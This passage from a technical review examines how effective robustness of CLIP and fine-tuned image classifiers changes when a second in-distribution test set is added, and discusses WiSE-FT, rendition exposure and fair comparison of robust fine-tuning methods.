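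Nobody checked these labels by hand, and the errors may not affect all models equally. Suppose most web captions containing "jaguar" accompany photos of cars. The test set would then label cars as the animal, and a CLIP model trained on similar captions might well make the same mistake and be marked correct. An ImageNet classifier would not make that mistake, so it would be marked wrong. Part of a web-trained model's advantage on such a test set could therefore come from familiarity with how people write captions.

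Accuracy on a LAION test set also depends on how the classes are weighted. Shi and colleagues gave every class the same number of images. When Shirali and Hardt instead weighted classes by how often they occur in LAION, the ImageNet classifiers lost another 5 to 10 points of accuracy.

### How much the second test set explains

For the comparison with LAION, Shi and colleagues fitted 107 models. The CLIP models were trained on 15 million images drawn at random from LAION. They left out ImageNet-A because its trend bends. The errors are mean absolute errors in percentage points.

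| Shifted test set | R², ImageNet only | Error, ImageNet only | R², ImageNet and LAION | Error, ImageNet and LAION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 9.23 | 0.982 | 1.32 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 7.90 | 0.937 | 2.10 |
| ObjectNet | 0.849 | 2.88 | 0.906 | 2.38 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.992 | 1.33 | 0.999 | 0.51 |

On ImageNet-R, a single line fit to all the models using ImageNet accuracy explains about a fifth of the variation, and a plane that also uses LAION accuracy explains nearly all of it. The improvement on ImageNet-Sketch is almost as large. On the other two sets, ImageNet accuracy is already a good predictor, so adding LAION accuracy helps less.

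The average ρ over the four shifts changes accordingly:

| Training data | Models | Single-ID ρ | Multi-ID ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 37 | −5.05 | −0.02 |
| LAION | 14 | +5.96 | 0.00 |
| Mixtures | 56 | +3.32 | +0.16 |

These single-ID scores are not directly comparable with those in most other papers because Shi and colleagues fitted the line to all 107 models, including the LAION ones. As a result, ordinary ImageNet models score −5.05 instead of about zero. The 11-point gap between the two groups is more informative, and the second test set removes practically all of it.

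The LAION models average 0.00 partly because their positive and negative scores cancel out. They score +1.77 on ObjectNet, −0.65 on ImageNet-R and −1.10 on ImageNet-Sketch. These are still small compared with their single-ID scores of +9.48 on ImageNet-R and +8.71 on ImageNet-Sketch.

The other pairs of datasets show similar but smaller effects. The average ρ of YFCC models falls from 2.59 to 0.77 points. With CIFAR-10 as the only ID set, ImageNet models average 2.58 points on three datasets that replicate or are related to CIFAR-10. Adding ImageNet as a second ID set reduces this average to 0.04. Miller and colleagues had found the same apparent advantage for ImageNet models on CIFAR-10.2.

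Shi and colleagues also scored downloaded models that they had not used in the fit. The models from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, were trained on all of LAION-400M and had a different architecture from the CLIP models in the testbed. Their average ρ fell from 22.59 to 1.30 points when measured against the plane. On ImageNet-R it fell from 39.80 to 7.49, leaving a sizeable advantage that the plane did not explain.

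The second test set did not always help. With it, the average error on ImageNet-Sketch rose from 1.49 to 4.16 points for a group of downloaded CLIP models trained on YFCC. SLIP, which combines CLIP training with training on images alone, still had an average ρ of 3.19 points. Shi and colleagues draw no conclusion from the SLIP result, because SLIP trains on heavily altered copies of the images, which may change the training distribution.

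### Does a score near zero mean no extra robustness?

Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models do not have better effective robustness than standard image classifiers. This is true of the multi-ID score, but pretraining on web images may still help under distribution shift, because the score controls for accuracy on a second in-distribution test set, and that accuracy may already reflect the benefit.

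Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) gave the earlier explanation of CLIP's robustness in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They used ImageNet as the only ID set and tested five possible causes: the number of training images, the kind of images, text in training, written prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss used to train CLIP. They relied mainly on ImageNet-Captions, which pairs 463,622 ImageNet training images with their original Flickr text. CLIP models trained on these pairs followed roughly the same line as ordinary classifiers trained on the same images with class labels. Starting from OpenAI's pretrained text encoder raised accuracy but not ρ.

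Fang and colleagues then tried to match CLIP's robustness without a language model. They pretrained a network on the YFCC images alone and fine-tuned it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images whose text named exactly one ImageNet class. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under distribution shift, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the full YFCC-15M set. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's and higher than that of models trained on ImageNet. They concluded that the training distribution was the main cause of CLIP's robustness and that the other factors contributed little or nothing.

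Language may matter more than previously thought. *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift* (2023) compared CLIP training with supervised training on CC3M, another set of captioned web images, and found that CLIP had a better relation between OOD and ID accuracy across several image encoders. Neither side disputes that the data have a large effect.

If web data cause the advantage, we should expect the multi-ID result. A model that has learned a lot from web images will do well on a web test set, so its accuracy there partly reflects what it gained from the data. The two papers' measurements are compatible, but Fang and colleagues count that gain as robustness, whereas Shi and colleagues treat it as a confounder to remove.

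A small invented model makes the point exact. Suppose a network has two abilities: p, which helps on all images, and q, which helps only on images more varied than ImageNet's. On the logit scale, let

- ImageNet accuracy be p,
- web accuracy be p + 1.5q − 0.5,
- OOD accuracy be p + q − 0.7.

An ImageNet model has q = 0 and a web-trained model has q = 0.6. Both score 75% on ImageNet, so p is 1.10 for each. The ImageNet model has a web accuracy of 64.5% and an OOD accuracy of 59.8%, while the web-trained model has 81.7% and 73.1%. The 13-point difference in OOD accuracy is entirely due to q.

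Solving the first two equations for p and q and substituting them into the third gives

logit(OOD) = ⅓ · logit(ImageNet) + ⅔ · logit(web) − 0.37

This plane predicts the OOD accuracy of both models exactly, so both have a multi-ID ρ of zero, and they still would if pretraining had raised q to 2 or 3. In this model, pretraining can have any amount of real benefit while the multi-ID score stays at zero, provided that the web test set also measures the ability responsible for that benefit.

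Statisticians call this a problem of bad controls. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2019) considers a treatment that affects an outcome through an intermediate variable. Controlling for the intermediate variable blocks the effect one wants to estimate, and controlling for a by-product of that variable blocks part of the effect. Here the treatment is the choice of pretraining data, the intermediate variable is what the network learns, and the by-product is accuracy on the LAION test set.

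The objection also applies to ImageNet accuracy, which depends on what the network learns too. Effective robustness removes part of a model's improvement by design, and adding a second ID set removes more. Neither version of ρ estimates the total effect of pretraining on OOD accuracy, which would require comparing the OOD accuracies of models that differ only in their pretraining data.

### Is the zero built into the fit?

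The group averages also call for caution because some of the fall to 0.00 may be an artifact of the least-squares fit. Least squares makes the errors average zero over the whole testbed on the logit scale. If one predictor were a label for each model's training dataset, the errors would also average zero within each group, however large the true difference between the groups. The second accuracy can act somewhat like such a label, because LAION models do better on LAION images than ImageNet models with the same ImageNet accuracy.

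That can't be the whole explanation, because more than half of the models are mixtures, and most of these lie close to the same plane. The OpenCLIP models are stronger evidence, since they had no influence on the fit and their average ρ still fell by 21 points. Accuracy on ImageNet and LAION together does largely determine these models' accuracy on the four shifted sets, as the plane describes.

*LCA-on-the-Line* (Shi, Gare and colleagues, 2024) studied 36 vision models trained on ImageNet and 39 vision-language models such as CLIP. It kept ImageNet as the only in-distribution (ID) set but replaced accuracy with the severity of a model's mistakes, measured using WordNet, a database that arranges concepts in a tree. Mistaking a cat for a dog is a mild error because the two share a nearby ancestor in the tree, while mistaking a cat for a car is a severe one. The model's score is the average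 severity over its wrong answers.

| Shifted test set | R² from ImageNet accuracy | R² from severity of mistakes on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.962 | 0.339 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.075 | 0.816 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.020 | 0.779 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.009 | 0.704 |
| ObjectNet | 0.273 | 0.915 |

When severity is used to predict OOD accuracy, both families fall on roughly one line for every shift except ImageNetV2. A ρ computed from that line would presumably be much smaller for CLIP than the usual ρ. The smaller value wouldn't by itself make CLIP's advantage less real, because severity may explain that advantage. *LCA-on-the-Line* presents the result as a possible explanation of why vision-language models generalise better, and nowhere suggests that they don't.

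The raw accuracies show that advantage. In the same paper, an ordinary ResNet-50 scores 73.3% on ImageNet and 36.1% on ImageNet-R, while a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder scores 57.9% and 56.2%. The CLIP model is 20 points more accurate on the renditions in ImageNet-R, regardless of which ID test set is chosen.

### Familiar images or better generalisation

Whether those 20 points count as robustness depends on how many renditions CLIP saw in training. If it saw many, the metric should remove the advantage. But if CLIP learned something from photographs that carries over to drawings, removing the advantage removes what researchers hoped to measure.

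Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They labelled thousands of images by hand as natural images or renditions and trained classifiers to sort the rest of LAION, after removing near-duplicates. At least 7.9% of LAION's images were renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's. They then trained CLIP from scratch on 57 million images, all natural, and compared it with CLIP trained on an equally large random sample of LAION.

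| Training images | Accuracy on natural test sets | Accuracy on rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 36.9 | 22.0 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.6 | 40.7 |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 37.3 | 40.5 |

Removing renditions from the training data hardly changed accuracy on the natural test sets but nearly halved it on renditions. With ImageNet as the ID test set, the model trained only on natural images had the same effective robustness as other LAION models on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, but much lower effective robustness on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

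An earlier experiment that seemed to show the opposite had left many renditions in its training data. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed training images that were more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's images are, and the resulting CLIP models were still far more robust than ImageNet models of comparable accuracy. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the pruned training set, about 11 million images, still consisted of renditions, because the pruning had removed only close matches to particular test drawings.

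In the multi-ID evaluation, the second ID set improved the fit most on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, where exposure to renditions matters most. A test set drawn from LAION probably contains some renditions, so accuracy on it would partly reflect that exposure. For these two shifts, a multi-ID score near zero is reasonable evidence that much of CLIP's apparent robustness was familiarity with this kind of image.

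The evidence is weaker for ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet. CLIP kept its advantage on natural shifts when trained without renditions, so something else about web data must produce it. Shirali and Hardt's findings make greater variety within each class a plausible cause. A model that handles odd viewpoints and cluttered backgrounds because it was trained on many of them is robust in the sense most users care about, but the multi-ID score does not count this robustness.

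Some later researchers have kept ImageNet as the only ID set for this reason or a similar one. *Interpreting CLIP* acknowledges that all models have about the same effective robustness once YFCC is added, but it uses ImageNet alone because it studies how CLIP's internal features differ from those of less robust models. That comparison requires a metric that separates more robust models from less robust ones.

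### Ranking models trained on the same data

The multi-ID score is meant for comparing models with different training data. Shi and colleagues also tested it on models with the same training data. They ranked each group of such models by the multi-ID and single-ID scores, then compared the rankings. For the single-ID ranking, they used the group's own dataset as the ID set, such as LAION for models trained on LAION.

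They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation (usually written τ, which stands for relative robustness here). It is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones.

| Models ranked | Second ID set | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
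| ImageNet | YFCC | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| ImageNet | LAION | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| YFCC | ImageNet | 0.03 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| LAION | ImageNet | −0.49 | 0.65 | −0.27 | 0.65 |

Agreement between the two metrics ranges from almost perfect to worse than chance. The 14 LAION models form 91 pairs, and a correlation of −0.49 means that the two metrics order 68 of those pairs differently. On ImageNet-R, they order only 16 differently.

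Noise probably accounts for some of this. The multi-ID scores of the LAION models on ImageNetV2 have a standard deviation of only 0.57 points. ImageNetV2 has ten images per class, so the 408 shared classes provide at most 4,080 images. With that many images, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 0.8 points. Testing all the models on the same images cancels part of that error, but an exact ranking of such similar models means little under either metric.

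There is also a systematic reason for the rankings to differ. For models trained only on ImageNet, LAION is another shifted test set, not an ID set. A model that does unusually well on LAION for its ImageNet accuracy has already shown some robustness, but the multi-ID baseline then predicts a higher OOD accuracy for it (as long as w_y is positive). If the model does equally well on sketches, the higher prediction can cancel that gain and leave its score near zero. The single-ID score avoids this problem when all the models share their training data.

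Shi and colleagues therefore advise using the multi-ID and single-ID scores together when comparing models trained on the same data. The single-ID score should carry more weight in those comparisons. When comparing models trained on different data, a large difference between the two scores shows how much of a model's apparent robustness can be predicted from its accuracy on data like its own training data.

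### Requirements for an ID test set

Whatever its source, an ID test set has to give the models clearly different accuracies. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) tests models that classify images of blood cells, and the shift is a change of scanner or laboratory. All of the models had ID accuracies between 98% and 99.7%, so the points formed a nearly vertical streak and the slope of the fitted line was close to arbitrary. As a result, ρ ranked the models in the same order as OOD accuracy did. A harder ID test set might have spread the models out, but with this one the raw accuracies were more informative than ρ.

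The multi-ID score also requires knowing what each model was trained on. OpenAI has not released the training data for its original CLIP models, so nobody outside OpenAI can hold out a matching test set or check how closely the obvious substitute, a LAION test set, matches that data. Shi and colleagues also assume that the ID sets resemble each other more than they resemble the shifted sets, which is doubtful for LAION and ImageNet-R if LAION contains many renditions. Each additional training dataset would need its own test set and many more models to fit the baseline. Weight averaging also makes it unclear what the training distribution of a WiSE-FT model is.

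## How the gains of robust fine-tuning change when rescored

Shi and colleagues also scored fine-tuned models with both baselines, the line that uses only ImageNet accuracy and the plane that adds accuracy on web images. WiSE-FT scored higher than standard fine-tuning under both, but adding the second ID test set cut its lead by more than half.

### WiSE-FT with one and two ID test sets

Shi and colleagues pretrained CLIP models on either YFCC-15M or LAION-15M, their random sample of 15 million LAION images. They then fine-tuned the models on ImageNet for 50,000 steps at two learning rates, 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, and used α = 0.5 for the WiSE-FT versions. They left all these models out of the fits, so least squares did not push the scores towards zero.

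The table gives the average ρ over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, with standard deviations across models.

| Pretraining data | Fine-tuning | Single-ID ρ | Multi-ID ρ | Change in predicted OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-15M | Standard | −1.29 ± 2.19 | +2.01 ± 1.38 | −3.30 |
| LAION-15M | WiSE-FT | +8.29 ± 1.04 | +4.68 ± 0.55 | +3.61 |
| YFCC-15M | Standard | −0.99 ± 1.76 | −0.25 ± 0.96 | −0.74 |
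| YFCC-15M | WiSE-FT | +3.30 ± 0.96 | +1.63 ± 0.80 | +1.67 |

The last column is the single-ID score minus the multi-ID score. A model's OOD accuracy is the same in both evaluations, so its score falls by as much as its predicted accuracy rises.

When effective robustness is computed with two ID test sets instead of one, WiSE-FT's lead over standard fine-tuning shrinks from 9.58 points to 2.67 for models pretrained on LAION, and from 4.29 to 1.88 for models pretrained on YFCC. The single-ID lead is more than twice as large for LAION models as for YFCC models, but with two ID test sets the leads differ by less than a point.

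The lead on each shifted test set shows where the difference comes from:

| Shifted test set | LAION, single-ID | LAION, multi-ID | YFCC, single-ID | YFCC, multi-ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 17.53 | 5.13 | 6.54 | 3.58 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 13.37 | 2.71 | 3.27 | 1.25 |
| ObjectNet | 5.59 | 2.57 | 5.54 | 2.43 |
| ImageNetV2 | 1.84 | 0.30 | 1.81 | 0.28 |

WiSE-FT leads in all sixteen comparisons. On ObjectNet and ImageNetV2, its lead is almost the same for both pretraining datasets. On the two sets of renditions, its lead when measured with a single ID test set is 10 to 11 points larger for LAION models. Adding the second ID test set removes most of that difference.

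A likely reason is that LAION contains many drawings, while YFCC, a collection of Flickr photographs, contains few. Results in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* fit this explanation. A zero-shot CLIP model pretrained on YFCC-15M scores 7.3% on ImageNet-Sketch, while one pretrained on CC12M, another captioned web dataset, scores 23.5%. Both use a ResNet-50 and have similar ImageNet accuracies (32.3% and 35.9%).

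### Why the lead shrinks

A short calculation shows what must have happened to the models' accuracy on web images. Let x be a model's ImageNet accuracy and y its accuracy on the web test set, both in logits. Fit a line y = cx + d across the testbed, and call u = y − (cx + d) the model's surplus. The surplus is how much better the model does on web images than its ImageNet accuracy would suggest. Substituting y = cx + d + u into the formula for the plane gives

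w_x·x + w_y·y + b = (w_x + w_y·c)·x + (b + w_y·d) + w_y·u

When all the fits use the same models, the first two terms on the right are exactly the single-ID line. On the logit scale, therefore,

two-ID prediction = single-ID prediction + w_y·u

Adding the second ID test set raised the average prediction for zero-shot web-trained models on all four shifts. These models should have a positive surplus, so the weight w_y is almost certainly positive on every shift. A prediction therefore rises when a model's surplus is positive and falls when it is negative. On every shift and with both pretraining datasets, the average prediction rose for WiSE-FT models and fell for standard fine-tuned models. WiSE-FT models were thus better on web images than their ImageNet accuracy suggested, and standard fine-tuned models were worse.

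WiSE-FT moves each weight halfway back to its value in the zero-shot model, so the averaged model probably forgets less of what it learned from web images. This would explain the difference, but it is an inference. Two other experiments support it, although neither measured accuracy on images like those in YFCC or LAION.

In *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned CLIP separately on nine tasks where its zero-shot accuracy was poor, such as recognising handwritten digits and satellite images. They then interpolated between the weights from before and after fine-tuning, choosing the mixing coefficient α on held-out data. Accuracy on the new tasks rose by 15 to 60 points, while accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than one point.

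*Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness* reports a similar effect for a ViT-B/16 pretrained on LAION-2B, a set of two billion web images, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. Further standard fine-tuning on other image sets lowered the model's ImageNet accuracy by an average of 28.5 points, compared with 9.6 points with WiSE-FT.

The smaller lead does not show that the larger one was inflated. The second ID test set is meant to correct for differences in training data, but a standard fine-tuned model and its WiSE-FT version were trained on the same images. They differ in how much they forgot, which partly determines their accuracy on web images. Controlling for that accuracy therefore removes some of the effect that WiSE-FT is supposed to have.

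The single-ID lead of 9.58 points is therefore more relevant to someone choosing between the two methods. The multi-ID lead of 2.67 points is more useful for studying how WiSE-FT works, because it estimates how much of the lead remains after accounting for accuracy on web images. Someone who suspects that WiSE-FT only prevents forgetting would check whether the remainder is above zero.

Equal ImageNet accuracy is also no longer enough to make the difference in ρ between two models independent of the baseline. It was enough with one ID test set, and *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* relies on this for its two main conclusions. With two ID test sets, the models must match on both, and methods that differ in how much they forget usually won't.

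### Does standard fine-tuning still lose robustness?

Earlier studies found that standard fine-tuning removes most of a pretrained model's effective robustness, and the single-ID scores of Shi and colleagues are consistent with this. Zero-shot LAION models averaged +5.96, and standard fine-tuned ones −1.29. With two ID test sets, the zero-shot models average 0.00 and the fine-tuned ones +2.01, so average effective robustness rises by 2 points instead of falling by about 7. For YFCC models, the fall shrinks from 3.6 points to 1.0.

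Rescoring can also change how WiSE-FT compares with zero-shot models. For OpenAI's CLIP, WiSE-FT had a lower single-ID ρ than the zero-shot model. In the two-ID evaluation, the WiSE-FT models pretrained on LAION average +4.68, higher than both the zero-shot LAION models in the testbed and the downloaded OpenCLIP models, at +1.30.

One reason to read these reversals cautiously is that the +2.01 for standard fine-tuning comes almost entirely from ImageNet-Sketch, where the score is +7.50. The average over the other three shifts is only +0.17. However, leaving out ImageNet-Sketch would not change WiSE-FT's multi-ID lead of 2.67 points.

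The plane also poorly predicts the ImageNet-Sketch accuracy of the standard fine-tuned LAION models. The average prediction error is 4.78 points with one ID test set and 7.50 with two. Since 7.50 is also the models' average ρ, all of them must lie on or above the plane. This could be real robustness, or fine-tuned models might follow a different plane, as fine-tuned networks followed a different line on iWildCam. They learn from web images first and ImageNet afterwards, whereas the models that define the plane learned from one dataset or from a mixture.

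The number of models is probably small, since Shi and colleagues pretrained CLIP with only two architectures, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, and fine-tuned at two learning rates. Results within a group also vary widely. On ImageNet-Sketch, the single-ID scores of the standard fine-tuned LAION models average 3.47 points, with a standard deviation of 4.67. The comparison with zero-shot models is even looser, because that group includes models pretrained on as little as 5% of the 15 million images.

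The loss of effective robustness under standard fine-tuning therefore disappears for these LAION models. This is weak evidence that standard fine-tuning is harmless, because it can still lower raw OOD accuracy, as it did for OpenAI's CLIP.

### Averaged weights have no clear training distribution

Shi and colleagues draw no definite conclusion about WiSE-FT. Their score requires an ID test set for each distribution a model was trained on, which for a standard fine-tuned model means the web images and ImageNet. A WiSE-FT model's weights are the average of two networks' weights, so no training run produced them. The same problem affects Model Soups.

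WiSE-FT can still be scored, because it uses no images beyond those used in pretraining and fine-tuning, and the formula needs only the model's accuracies. A score of +4.68 still means the model is 4.68 points more accurate under shift than the plane predicts from its two ID accuracies.

That number is harder to interpret because nobody knows what mixture of LAION and ImageNet, if any, an averaged network corresponds to. The two ID test sets represent the training data of a model trained on a known mixture of the two, but they may not fairly measure an averaged network's accuracy on familiar data. Some of its positive score may therefore be due to a poor match between the test sets and the model.

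OpenAI has not released CLIP's pretraining data, a more practical obstacle that rules out a proper two-ID evaluation of the model behind WiSE-FT's 8.3-point gain over standard fine-tuning under distribution shift. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned models pretrained on 15 million images, compared with CLIP's 400 million, so their results may not predict how much of the 8.3 points would remain under that evaluation.

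### Rescoring other methods

No later study appears to have scored other robust fine-tuning methods with two ID test sets. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) compares several ways of fine-tuning CLIP and calls LP-FT and WiSE-FT well balanced, but that judgement covers more than effective robustness.

The closest rescoring is in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness*, which changes the single ID test set instead of adding a second. Its benchmark, ImageNet-RIB, uses eight test sets usually reserved for measuring OOD accuracy. It fine-tunes a model on one, tests it on the other seven, and repeats this for all eight. The main score is the average change in OOD accuracy from the pretrained model, which is τ. An appendix also calculates ρ, using accuracy on held-out images from the fine-tuning set as ID accuracy.

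The table gives both scores for two ViT-B/16 models, one pretrained on ImageNet and the other pretrained on LAION-2B and then fine-tuned on ImageNet before the benchmark. LoRA freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small number of additional ones. Model Soups here averages the pretrained model with three fine-tuned versions.

| Method | τ, ImageNet | ρ, ImageNet | τ, LAION-2B | ρ, LAION-2B |
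|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | +1.3 | −17.6 | −38.1 | −31.7 |
| Linear probing | +0.7 | −11.4 | −2.0 | −9.7 |
| LoRA | +0.9 | −3.7 | −3.6 | −0.3 |
| LP-FT | +2.3 | −17.3 | −37.1 | −30.9 |
| WiSE-FT | +3.6 | −11.6 | −21.6 | −21.9 |
| Model Soups | +3.9 | −12.7 | −17.9 | −21.4 |

(The two scores come from slightly different training runs, because calculating ρ required setting aside a fifth of each fine-tuning set.)

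WiSE-FT beats standard fine-tuning on both scores with both models, but the best method depends on the score. For the ImageNet model, Model Soups has the highest τ and LoRA the highest ρ, by a wide margin. LoRA's high ρ seems to come from learning very little. After LoRA fine-tuning on ImageNet-Sketch, this model correctly classified only 39.0% of the images it was fine-tuned on, compared with 96.0% after standard fine-tuning. Low ID accuracy makes a high ρ easier to reach, so in this benchmark ρ favours a method that learns little from fine-tuning.

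All the values of ρ are negative, which the paper attributes to a mismatch in classes between datasets. For example, ImageNet-R has 200 classes, so fine-tuning on it teaches a model nothing about the other 800 in ImageNet-Sketch. The scores are therefore informative only for comparing methods.

The benchmark also shows how much WiSE-FT's gain depends on training settings. Its τ of −21.6 for the LAION-2B model was obtained with equal averaging (α = 0.5), as in the experiments of Shi and colleagues. With α = 0.1, which gives the pretrained weights nine-tenths of the average, τ is −2.4. That α was the best of nine values on the test results themselves, so the comparison favours WiSE-FT. Standard fine-tuning improved more, from −38.1 to −4.8, with a different optimiser and a learning rate a hundred times smaller. When the reference model is badly tuned, a robust fine-tuning method has much more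 robustness to recover, whichever score is used.

### Test sets that resemble the pretraining data

Both scores are also less reliable if a web-trained model was trained on images similar to those in the usual OOD test sets. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* was the first large test of this. About 3.1% of the images in ImageNet-Sketch had near duplicates in LAION-400M, while 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training set. CLIP's accuracy was 35% on sketches with no close counterpart in the training data and as high as 69% on those with a near-exact copy.

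To see how much this mattered, the researchers added ImageNet's training images to a deduplicated LAION. For each image in a test set, they then found the most similar ImageNet training image and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that one. They measured similarity by comparing image vectors from a CLIP model.

For ImageNet-Sketch, removing the closest matches eliminated 8.3 million of the 201 million training images. A CLIP model trained on the rest scored 44.8% on the sketches, down from 50.2%, and its ImageNet accuracy hardly changed. The line for ImageNet-trained models predicts only about 14% at that ImageNet accuracy, so effective robustness (ρ) fell from about 36 points to about 31. Near-copies therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage on sketches.

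The less similar drawings that remained in the pruned data explain much more. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that CLIP loses accuracy on renditions when trained without them, and the loss is even larger after they removed images of the wrong kind from the test sets, such as photographs in ImageNet-R. On the cleaned rendition sets, the model trained on natural images scored 17.8%, and one trained on a random LAION sample of equal size scored 39.6%. The relative loss was about the same with 4 million training images as with 57 million, so more data of the same kind would probably not close the gap.

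Photographs did help somewhat with renditions, as models trained on more natural images needed far fewer added renditions to reach the same accuracy on drawings. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) concludes from specially constructed training sets that CLIP has to see diverse styles of image before it can generalise to a new one. Even then, it can fail on new combinations of familiar styles and classes, such as sketches of dogs after training on sketches of cats and photographs of dogs.

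This matters for robust fine-tuning because ImageNet contains very few renditions. Ordinary fine-tuning on it does little to preserve a model's ability to recognize drawings, while averaging with the zero-shot weights probably preserves some of that ability. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch account for about 80% of WiSE-FT's single-ID lead for LAION models, so much of that lead may come from the retained ability to recognize drawings. That ability is useful for classifying drawings, but it is poor evidence that WiSE-FT would help as much on a shift that the pretraining data did not cover.

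This objection applies less to WiSE-FT's lead on ObjectNet, because the pruning study found no significant difference in how closely ImageNet and LAION resemble ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and ImageNetV2. With one ID test set, that lead is about 5.5 points for either pretraining dataset, and it falls to about 2.5 points with two ID test sets.

A more direct test would use images that web-trained models are unlikely to have seen. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that common corruptions such as blur and compression artifacts are widespread in web data. They designed six stranger distortions, including one that rebuilds a picture as a mosaic of other pictures and one that breaks it into bent vertical lines. By a standard measure of distance between image collections, LAION-C is about 70 from LAION, while ImageNet-C, the older benchmark of common corruptions, is about 40 from it.

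LAION-C also separates models better. The accuracies of nine models pretrained on LAION-2B had a standard deviation of about 27 points on LAION-C, compared with about 10 on other common OOD sets. If a robust fine-tuning method kept its lead on LAION-C, that lead probably wouldn't come from familiarity with the test images. But LAION-C's distortions are artificial, and robustness to artificial shifts hasn't reliably predicted robustness to natural ones.

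## Comparing two methods and reporting the result

Papers on robust fine-tuning usually claim that one method beats another. A ρ for each finished model can't settle that claim, because the methods seldom end with the same ID accuracy and researchers seldom tune them equally hard. A fair comparison follows these steps:

1. Start both methods from the same checkpoint and fine-tune them on the same data.
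2. Try equally many settings for each, and choose among them with held-out ID images, never with labels from the shifted test sets.
3. Compare the methods at equal ID accuracy, or plot OOD against ID accuracy over a range of settings.
4. Repeat the runs with several random seeds, and include a task on which the zero-shot model is weak.
5. Report ID accuracy, OOD accuracy on every shift, and ρ with a description of its baseline.

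Five recent papers that fine-tune CLIP ViT-B/16 on ImageNet show why each step matters:

- Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models*, proposed DiVE, which lets fine-tuning move CLIP's image and text vectors only if they all move by about the same amount in the same direction.
- Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, proposed FRR-FT, which keeps the model's outputs on altered training images close to those of the zero-shot model.
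- Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling*, proposed GMixout, which trains a random tenth of the weights at a time and holds the rest at a running average.
- Morelli and colleagues proposed SAE-FT, which discourages the image encoder from using visual features that were inactive in the zero-shot model.
- *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* introduced the ED penalty (for "effective degree"), which discourages predictions that change in a complicated way as one image blends into another.

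### The same checkpoint, data and reference runs

A paper can misreport which checkpoint it used. Suzuki and colleagues describe their ViT-B/16 as pretrained on LAION-400M. But its zero-shot accuracies on ImageNet and four of the shifts match, to the last decimal, the ones Morelli and colleagues list for OpenAI's ViT-B/16. Either the description is mistaken or the zero-shot row comes from another model. Readers can catch such problems only if papers print the zero-shot accuracies.

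A method can also score higher because it uses extra data. DiVE builds on FLYP, which fine-tunes both of CLIP's encoders with the contrastive loss from pretraining. FLYP uses only ImageNet, while DiVE also uses CC3M, a set of about three million captioned web images. DiVE's average accuracy over the five shifts is 3.7 points higher than FLYP's. When Suzuki and colleagues added the same captioned images to FLYP's training data, DiVE's lead shrank to 1.8 points. About half of the original lead therefore came from having the extra data, not from how DiVE uses it.

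The reference runs matter as much. The table below gives each paper's results for standard fine-tuning and for its new method. To make the papers comparable, the OOD column averages only the four shifts that all five use, which excludes ObjectNet.

| Paper | Standard fine-tuning, ID | Standard fine-tuning, OOD | New method, ID | New method, OOD | OOD gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morelli and colleagues (SAE-FT) | 81.3 | 59.1 | 82.9 | 64.6 | 5.5 |
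| Suzuki and colleagues (DiVE) | 81.3 | 55.3 | 82.5 | 64.7 | 9.4 |
| Yuan and colleagues (FRR-FT) | 81.3 | 54.6 | 83.3 | 63.0 | 8.4 |
| Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (GMixout) | 83.7 | 56.5 | 82.8 | 60.7 | 4.2 |
| *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity* (ED) | 81.4 | 54.6 | 82.2 | 56.4 | 1.8 |

SAE-FT and DiVE reach almost the same OOD accuracy, but DiVE's gain looks much larger because its reference run was 3.8 points worse. A reader who compared only the gains would rank the two methods wrongly.

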